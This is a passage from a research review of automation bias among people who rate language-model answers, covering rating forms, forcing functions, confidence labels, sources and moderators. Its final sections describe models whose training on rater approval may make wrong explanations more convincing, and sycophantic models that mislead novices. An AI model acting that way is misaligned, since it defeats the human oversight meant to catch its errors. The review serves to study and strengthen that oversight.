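A rating form can require a separate verdict on each claim in an answer, or each item in a rubric, instead of one verdict on the whole answer. This should make it harder to approve an answer on a general impression. Jain and colleagues had people rate single sentences because reliable gold labels were easier to collect for sentences, but they did not compare this with rating whole answers.

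Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) later tested a related design in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as recognizing deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one version, Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions, filled in answers that raters could edit where it was confident, and left the other questions to the rater. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason.

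Both designs made raters worse at correcting the model. On items Gemini got wrong, the combined vote of three raters was right 36.2% of the time without assistance and 21.8% with the smaller, partly completed questions. On items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when raters saw Sonnet's list of answers. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with the smaller questions and 7.3 points with the list. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without assistance, 64.5% with the smaller questions and 61.7% with the list.

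The results for detailed plans by AI agents come closest to a false positive rate. The raters misjudged 10.3% of the unsafe plans when working alone, 15.1% with Gemini's questions and 18.8% with Sonnet's list, though both designs helped them recognize safe plans.

Raters often had little to do on the smaller questions because Gemini had already answered them. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about giving raters completed forms than about splitting a task. The comparisons are also observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Raters often took considerably longer with assistance and were not consistently more accurate.

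A blank form would avoid giving raters the model's verdict, but it could make them reject more right answers. Suppose a form lists five claims, and an answer fails if the rater marks any claim false. The rater catches 70% of false claims and wrongly marks 4% of true ones. An answer with one false claim will then fail about 75% of the time, but so will 18% of answers with no errors. The rater in the first section's example, who gave a single verdict, rejected 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A claim-level form therefore needs testing on right answers as well as wrong ones. It will also usually take longer, because it requires five verdicts instead of one.

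If a model writes the list of claims, it can leave one out. A rater who works down the list may never consider the missing claim, which would be an omission error. In Jain's experiment, raters saw a warning that the list might be incomplete.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, came from medicine, where they include checklists and required pauses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. One group answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

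Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two comparison groups saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Some participants worked without AI. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows.

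| Share of questions on which people identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing people to think reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. They were still much less accurate when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The averages also suggest a small loss of accuracy when the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy barely changed. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

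People were modestly less satisfied with the forcing designs, which they rated as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for immediate advice). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a developer who chose a design by user ratings might choose one that encourages deference.

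The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. On questions where the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of high scorers who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier task of finding the right ingredient.

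The 30-second wait adds substantial time to short tasks. Participants took 15 minutes on average for the whole study, which included 26 questions and two questionnaires. Answering first also takes extra work, and it is harder to arrange when raters are judging a model's answer. A developer could hide an assistant's verdict until the rater has judged the answer. But to keep the answer itself from influencing the rater, the developer would have to ask for the rater's own solution first, which may take far longer than a rating.

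Questions that prompt reflection have had mixed results with longer text. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

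People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions were less accurate than the control group. The paper recommends the questions about assumptions, but its results don't show that they are better than asking no questions. The questions did not significantly increase overall mental workload. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

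### Showing where a model is uncertain

Confidence labels seem to affect people's impressions of both right and wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers had a label, percentage or phrase indicating high or low confidence. The confidence shown did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

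People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and that of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. Whether an answer was correct made almost exactly the same difference to its rating. The confidence mark had a similar effect on ratings of right and wrong answers. But the experiment recorded impressions, and participants had no reason to investigate the answers or decide whether to act on them.

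In interviews with eight other people, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was right. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so saw no need to check. A label meant to guide checking could lead people who read it this way not to check at all.

Marking only the doubtful passages shows raters where to look, but *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain passages, warns that people may assume the unmarked text has been checked. The danger is greatest when a model confidently repeats the same mistake in every answer, because a measure based on the consistency of its answers then shows little uncertainty.

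*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested marks at different levels of detail. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors. Marking larger units, which the study calls relations, did not increase agreement, but people clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking. A single mark for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

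Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

Wording can have a much larger effect than the labels did in Warren's experiment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% with "I believe it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". At 4% reliance, people must be rejecting nearly all the right answers introduced that way, along with the wrong ones.

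### Source links and visible contradictions

Raters can check a source, but they have to take a confidence label on trust. The source helps only if they open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. In Warren's experiment, source icons did not significantly change how accurate people thought the answer was, but the icons were part of a screenshot, so nobody could click on them.

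*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared sources with explanations and found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. According to Warren and colleagues, people in that study who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Several of Warren's interviewees said opening sources could feel like too much effort and preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim. Jain's experiment provided similar quoted evidence, which improved accuracy without increasing deference to wrong verdicts.

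Highlighting can make evidence easier to find, but it may also make an answer look better supported than it is. *HoT* (2025), which has a model highlight the facts behind its answer, warns that the highlights may persuade people to accept wrong answers. It suggests having another model rate each highlight and showing the rating by the strength of the highlight's color. In a small automated test, highlights in wrong answers received low ratings more than twice as often as those in right answers.

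*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. Readers can spot these in the answer itself, without opening another page. But a developer can't count on this, because a wrong explanation may be consistent. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, training made the model's arguments more consistent without making its answers more accurate.

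A developer could show raters two of the model's answers that contradict each other, but the two opposing arguments in Jain's experiment made no significant difference.

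## Which findings from cockpits and clinics hold for raters of model text

Several remedies for over-acceptance, such as forced pauses and reminders to verify, come from medicine and aviation. Whether they help raters depends partly on the conditions that strengthen or weaken automation bias, called moderators. Researchers have tested some of these moderators with language-model answers. Most of the participants were solving problems with a model's help, not rating answers for pay, so the results should be applied to raters with some caution.

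### Explanations

Cockpit aids and prescription warnings gave few reasons for their advice, so the classic studies provide little evidence on whether reasons help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes the usual hope that an explanation will let a doctor understand and verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether explanations help people recognize wrong answers. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

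The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. They compared how well the models' confidence and people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

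| | Model's internal confidence | People who read its usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations. People also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the test included so many difficult questions that the models got only 50% to 63% right, which is lower than someone who knew how well chatbots usually do would have expected.

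In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a level of certainty, in about nine words. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the same answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure of this ability was 54% for the longest versions and 57% for the shortest, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

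Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence considerably. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

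Most participants therefore had good reason to defer, and the researchers told those who saw trivia questions not to look anything up. The experiment shows that longer text persuades people, but it doesn't show that participants skipped a check they could have made.

Specialists don't necessarily benefit from seeing a model's reasoning either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases, saw a model's response and tried again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show the size of the effect. But the physicians tended to give biased responses neutral or negative ratings, so they may have sensed a problem they couldn't correct. If so, developers who need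 only ratings have less reason to worry than the diagnoses suggest.

Explanations seem to help mainly when they make checking easy, as the drawn routes did in the large mazes. A paragraph about contract law usually doesn't make checking easy, because a rater can follow the argument without learning whether its facts are true.

### Reliability of the system

In the classic account, people check a machine less when it is usually right and more after they notice a failure. With chatbots, people have been slow to react even to very poor advice.

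In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult a chatbot while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers had altered the chatbot to be wrong about half the time. The three experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In one experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. If half the advice was wrong, only about 54% of the advice they followed was correct.

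These participants could have worked out the puzzles themselves. Digital Today reports that those using the chatbot did better than a control group without it when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Some of them must have accepted errors they would otherwise have avoided.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people also followed a model that was usually wrong. The researchers chose the model because it did poorly on their questions, so that deferring to it couldn't be sensible. Participants were right 9% of the time with its help and 27% without it, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying participants for correct answers raised their accuracy with the model only to 16%.

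Participants may not have realized how bad the advice was. Beck's annotators, who received no feedback, also did not become more careful after early errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*.

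Because the experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, it can't show which one mattered. But pay alone had modest effects in the other studies, so the feedback probably contributed. People seem to resume checking after a failure only if they find out about it, and raters of difficult answers often don't. None of these experiments compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one under otherwise equal conditions, so they don't show how much a good record reduces checking.

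### Time pressure and workload

Pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly and made more mistakes. The effect appears to hold for chatbot answers. With a 30-second limit, Shaw and Nave's participants overturned fewer of the wrong answers, a drop of 12 percentage points, according to Digital Today. Time limits also lowered accuracy in general, so part of the drop may reflect people having too little time to solve the puzzle rather than being more willing to defer.

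*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* measured deference more directly, though its aid was not a language model. Participants judged whether two faces matched, saw the aid's decision and could then change their answer. They changed it in 17.7% of trials under high time pressure and 14.8% under low pressure. Here, greater reliance came with larger accuracy gains because the aid gave useful advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, calls the wider evidence on time pressure ambiguous and suggests the effect depends on the task.

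More time doesn't reliably undo the harm. Recchia and colleagues' participants researched each answer for 20 minutes and still did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking a claim barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). Beck and colleagues also found almost no correlation, but after they adjusted for other differences between annotators, slower annotators missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms.

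A deadline may also change when a model's help is useful. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) asked people to write essays. When time was short, those who had a model from the start wrote better essays than those who worked alone first. With enough time, those who had a model from the start tended to write worse essays, and remembered less of the source material than people without a model. If rating works the same way, asking raters to answer on their own first will help least when they are in a hurry.

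Whether workload strengthens automation bias among raters is untested, because none of the experiments with model answers gave people a second task to do at the same time. In Skitka's simulator, a joystick task competed for attention throughout. In the prescribing study, interruptions made no difference.

### Experience

Very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often than beginners, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

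Specialists can also rely too little on AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes research in which experts did this while novices relied on the advice too much. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An expert rater might therefore approve fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

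The setting in which people work may affect automation bias as much as their knowledge does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified seven studies in which specialists did tasks from their own field. Three found much weaker automation bias than other studies had, and four found none. Several studies that found clear evidence of the bias used crowd workers who knew and cared little about the tasks. The specialists had both more knowledge and more reason to take care, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

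With model text, Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to answer more than half of the questions on a topic correctly with people who expected to answer fewer. For GPT-3.5's answers, the first group scored 60% on the measure in the table above and the second 58%, which is no real evidence of a difference. But the groups were based on how much people thought they knew, which can differ from how much they actually knew. Wu and Aji's better-educated raters preferred correct answers more often than crowd workers did, and Shaw and Nave's participants who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) corrected more of the chatbot's mistakes. Care and general ability may therefore help even without specialist knowledge.

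A better test would have specialists and beginners judge the same answers from a current model, both right and wrong.

### Training, accountability and working in pairs

In the flight simulator, explaining automation bias to people reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A short lesson about ChatGPT made no significant difference to how often high school students adopted its wrong recommendations in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). Some students received a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved math puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time, and they adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The experiment had 36 students (*High school students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*), so it could have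 missed a useful effect.

The effect of longer training on automation bias remains untested, because the Pakistan trial had no untrained group. People can know that a model makes mistakes without knowing which answer to doubt. That may be why trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* still did better with ratings that included a colored traffic light for each recommendation.

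Even among pilots, the evidence on accountability is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but none of the experiments with model answers described here compared people who were told they would have to defend their verdicts with people who were not. Shaw and Nave's bonus and feedback come closest, but being paid for correct answers is different from having to explain mistakes to a supervisor.

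A second crew member in the simulator didn't reduce errors of either kind. None of these studies tested two raters working together on a model's answer, but some combined separate verdicts. If three raters each approve 40% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve 35%. If each approves 60%, a majority will approve 65%, so voting makes the result worse. In Shi and colleagues' study, three-person votes missed most of Gemini's mistakes, even when the raters had no assistance.

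Showing every rater the same suggestion can also make their mistakes less independent. Beck and colleagues cite research in which the errors of people who corrected machine-made labels were more systematic than those of people who labeled from scratch.

### How the task differs

A gauge gives a reading that doesn't depend on the automated aid's advice. The two usually fail separately, so a pilot has good reason to be more confident when they agree. A rater may have only a model's answer and the model's own argument for it, which tend to fail together. Steyvers and colleagues suggest one reason is that, once its answer is fixed, a model may produce whatever explanation makes that answer seem most likely.

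Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If an independent source agrees with 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, agreement raises the chance that an answer is right to 97%. If the model's own argument sounds convincing for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, a convincing argument raises the chance only to 82%. A rater who gives that argument as much weight as the independent source's agreement will be far too confident in the answer.

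Reminders to verify are less effective for raters of model text. The students in Skitka's experiment knew which gauge to check, but a rater first has to find an independent source, and a reminder can't help if there is none. Quoted sources, like those Jain and colleagues showed raters, partly replace the gauge, although the AI chose the quotations.

Model text also includes reasons, whereas a cockpit aid gives a short directive. One classic remedy is to have an aid supply information without recommending an action. Deleting the conclusion of a model's answer doesn't achieve this if the remaining text still supports that conclusion. Making people justify their decisions, another remedy, is also less effective when the model supplies reasons. A pilot who shuts down an engine has to say what confirmed the fire, but a rater can repeat the model's argument without checking it.

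Fluent reasons could plausibly make automation bias worse, but Sánchez found no clinical studies that tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice with and without an argument, and compare them with people who had no advice. Steyvers and colleagues made the first comparison for lay people's confidence, but not the second.

Finally, unlike a cockpit aid, a model may be trained on its raters' verdicts. The errors they catch may then become rarer while the ones they miss survive, whereas a cockpit aid's faults stay the same whether or not pilots notice them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models' explanations too convincing, because people prefer long and detailed ones, but they did not test the idea. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks, and argues that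 novices are especially vulnerable because they struggle to ask good questions and verify the replies.

This weakens remedies that rely on familiarity with a system's mistakes, such as practice on known errors or an early failure that puts people on guard. A rater who has learned to spot invented statistics will be less prepared for a model whose training has replaced them with real but misleading ones. Developers would have to keep updating practice examples and planted errors. The problem is smaller where automatic tests supply the reward. Its usual size is uncertain because Wen and colleagues' experiment is disputed.

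No classic finding clearly reverses for model text, but the direct evidence is thin for most of them.

| Moderator | Cockpits and clinics | Closest test with model answers | Does the finding hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A good record reduces checking, and a noticed failure restores it | People followed 80% of wrong advice from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Feedback with a bonus doubled rejections | Partly. People seem to need feedback to notice failures, and the effect of a good record is untested |
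| Time pressure | Less checking and more errors | A 30-second limit cut corrections of wrong answers by 12 points | Probably holds |
| Workload | Competing tasks draw attention away, though interruptions had no effect on prescribing | None | Untested |
| Experience | Often reduces errors but rarely removes them | Self-rated knowledge made no difference, while better-educated raters did better | Unclear for specialists |
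| Accountability | Mixed results | None | Untested |
| Training | Reduces commission errors, not omission errors | A short text had no significant effect on 36 students | Not confirmed |
| Working in pairs | No clear benefit | Votes of three raters still missed most of the model's errors | Untested for raters who work together |
| Explanations | Little tested, but expected to help | Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people spot errors | The expectation fails unless the explanation makes checking easy |
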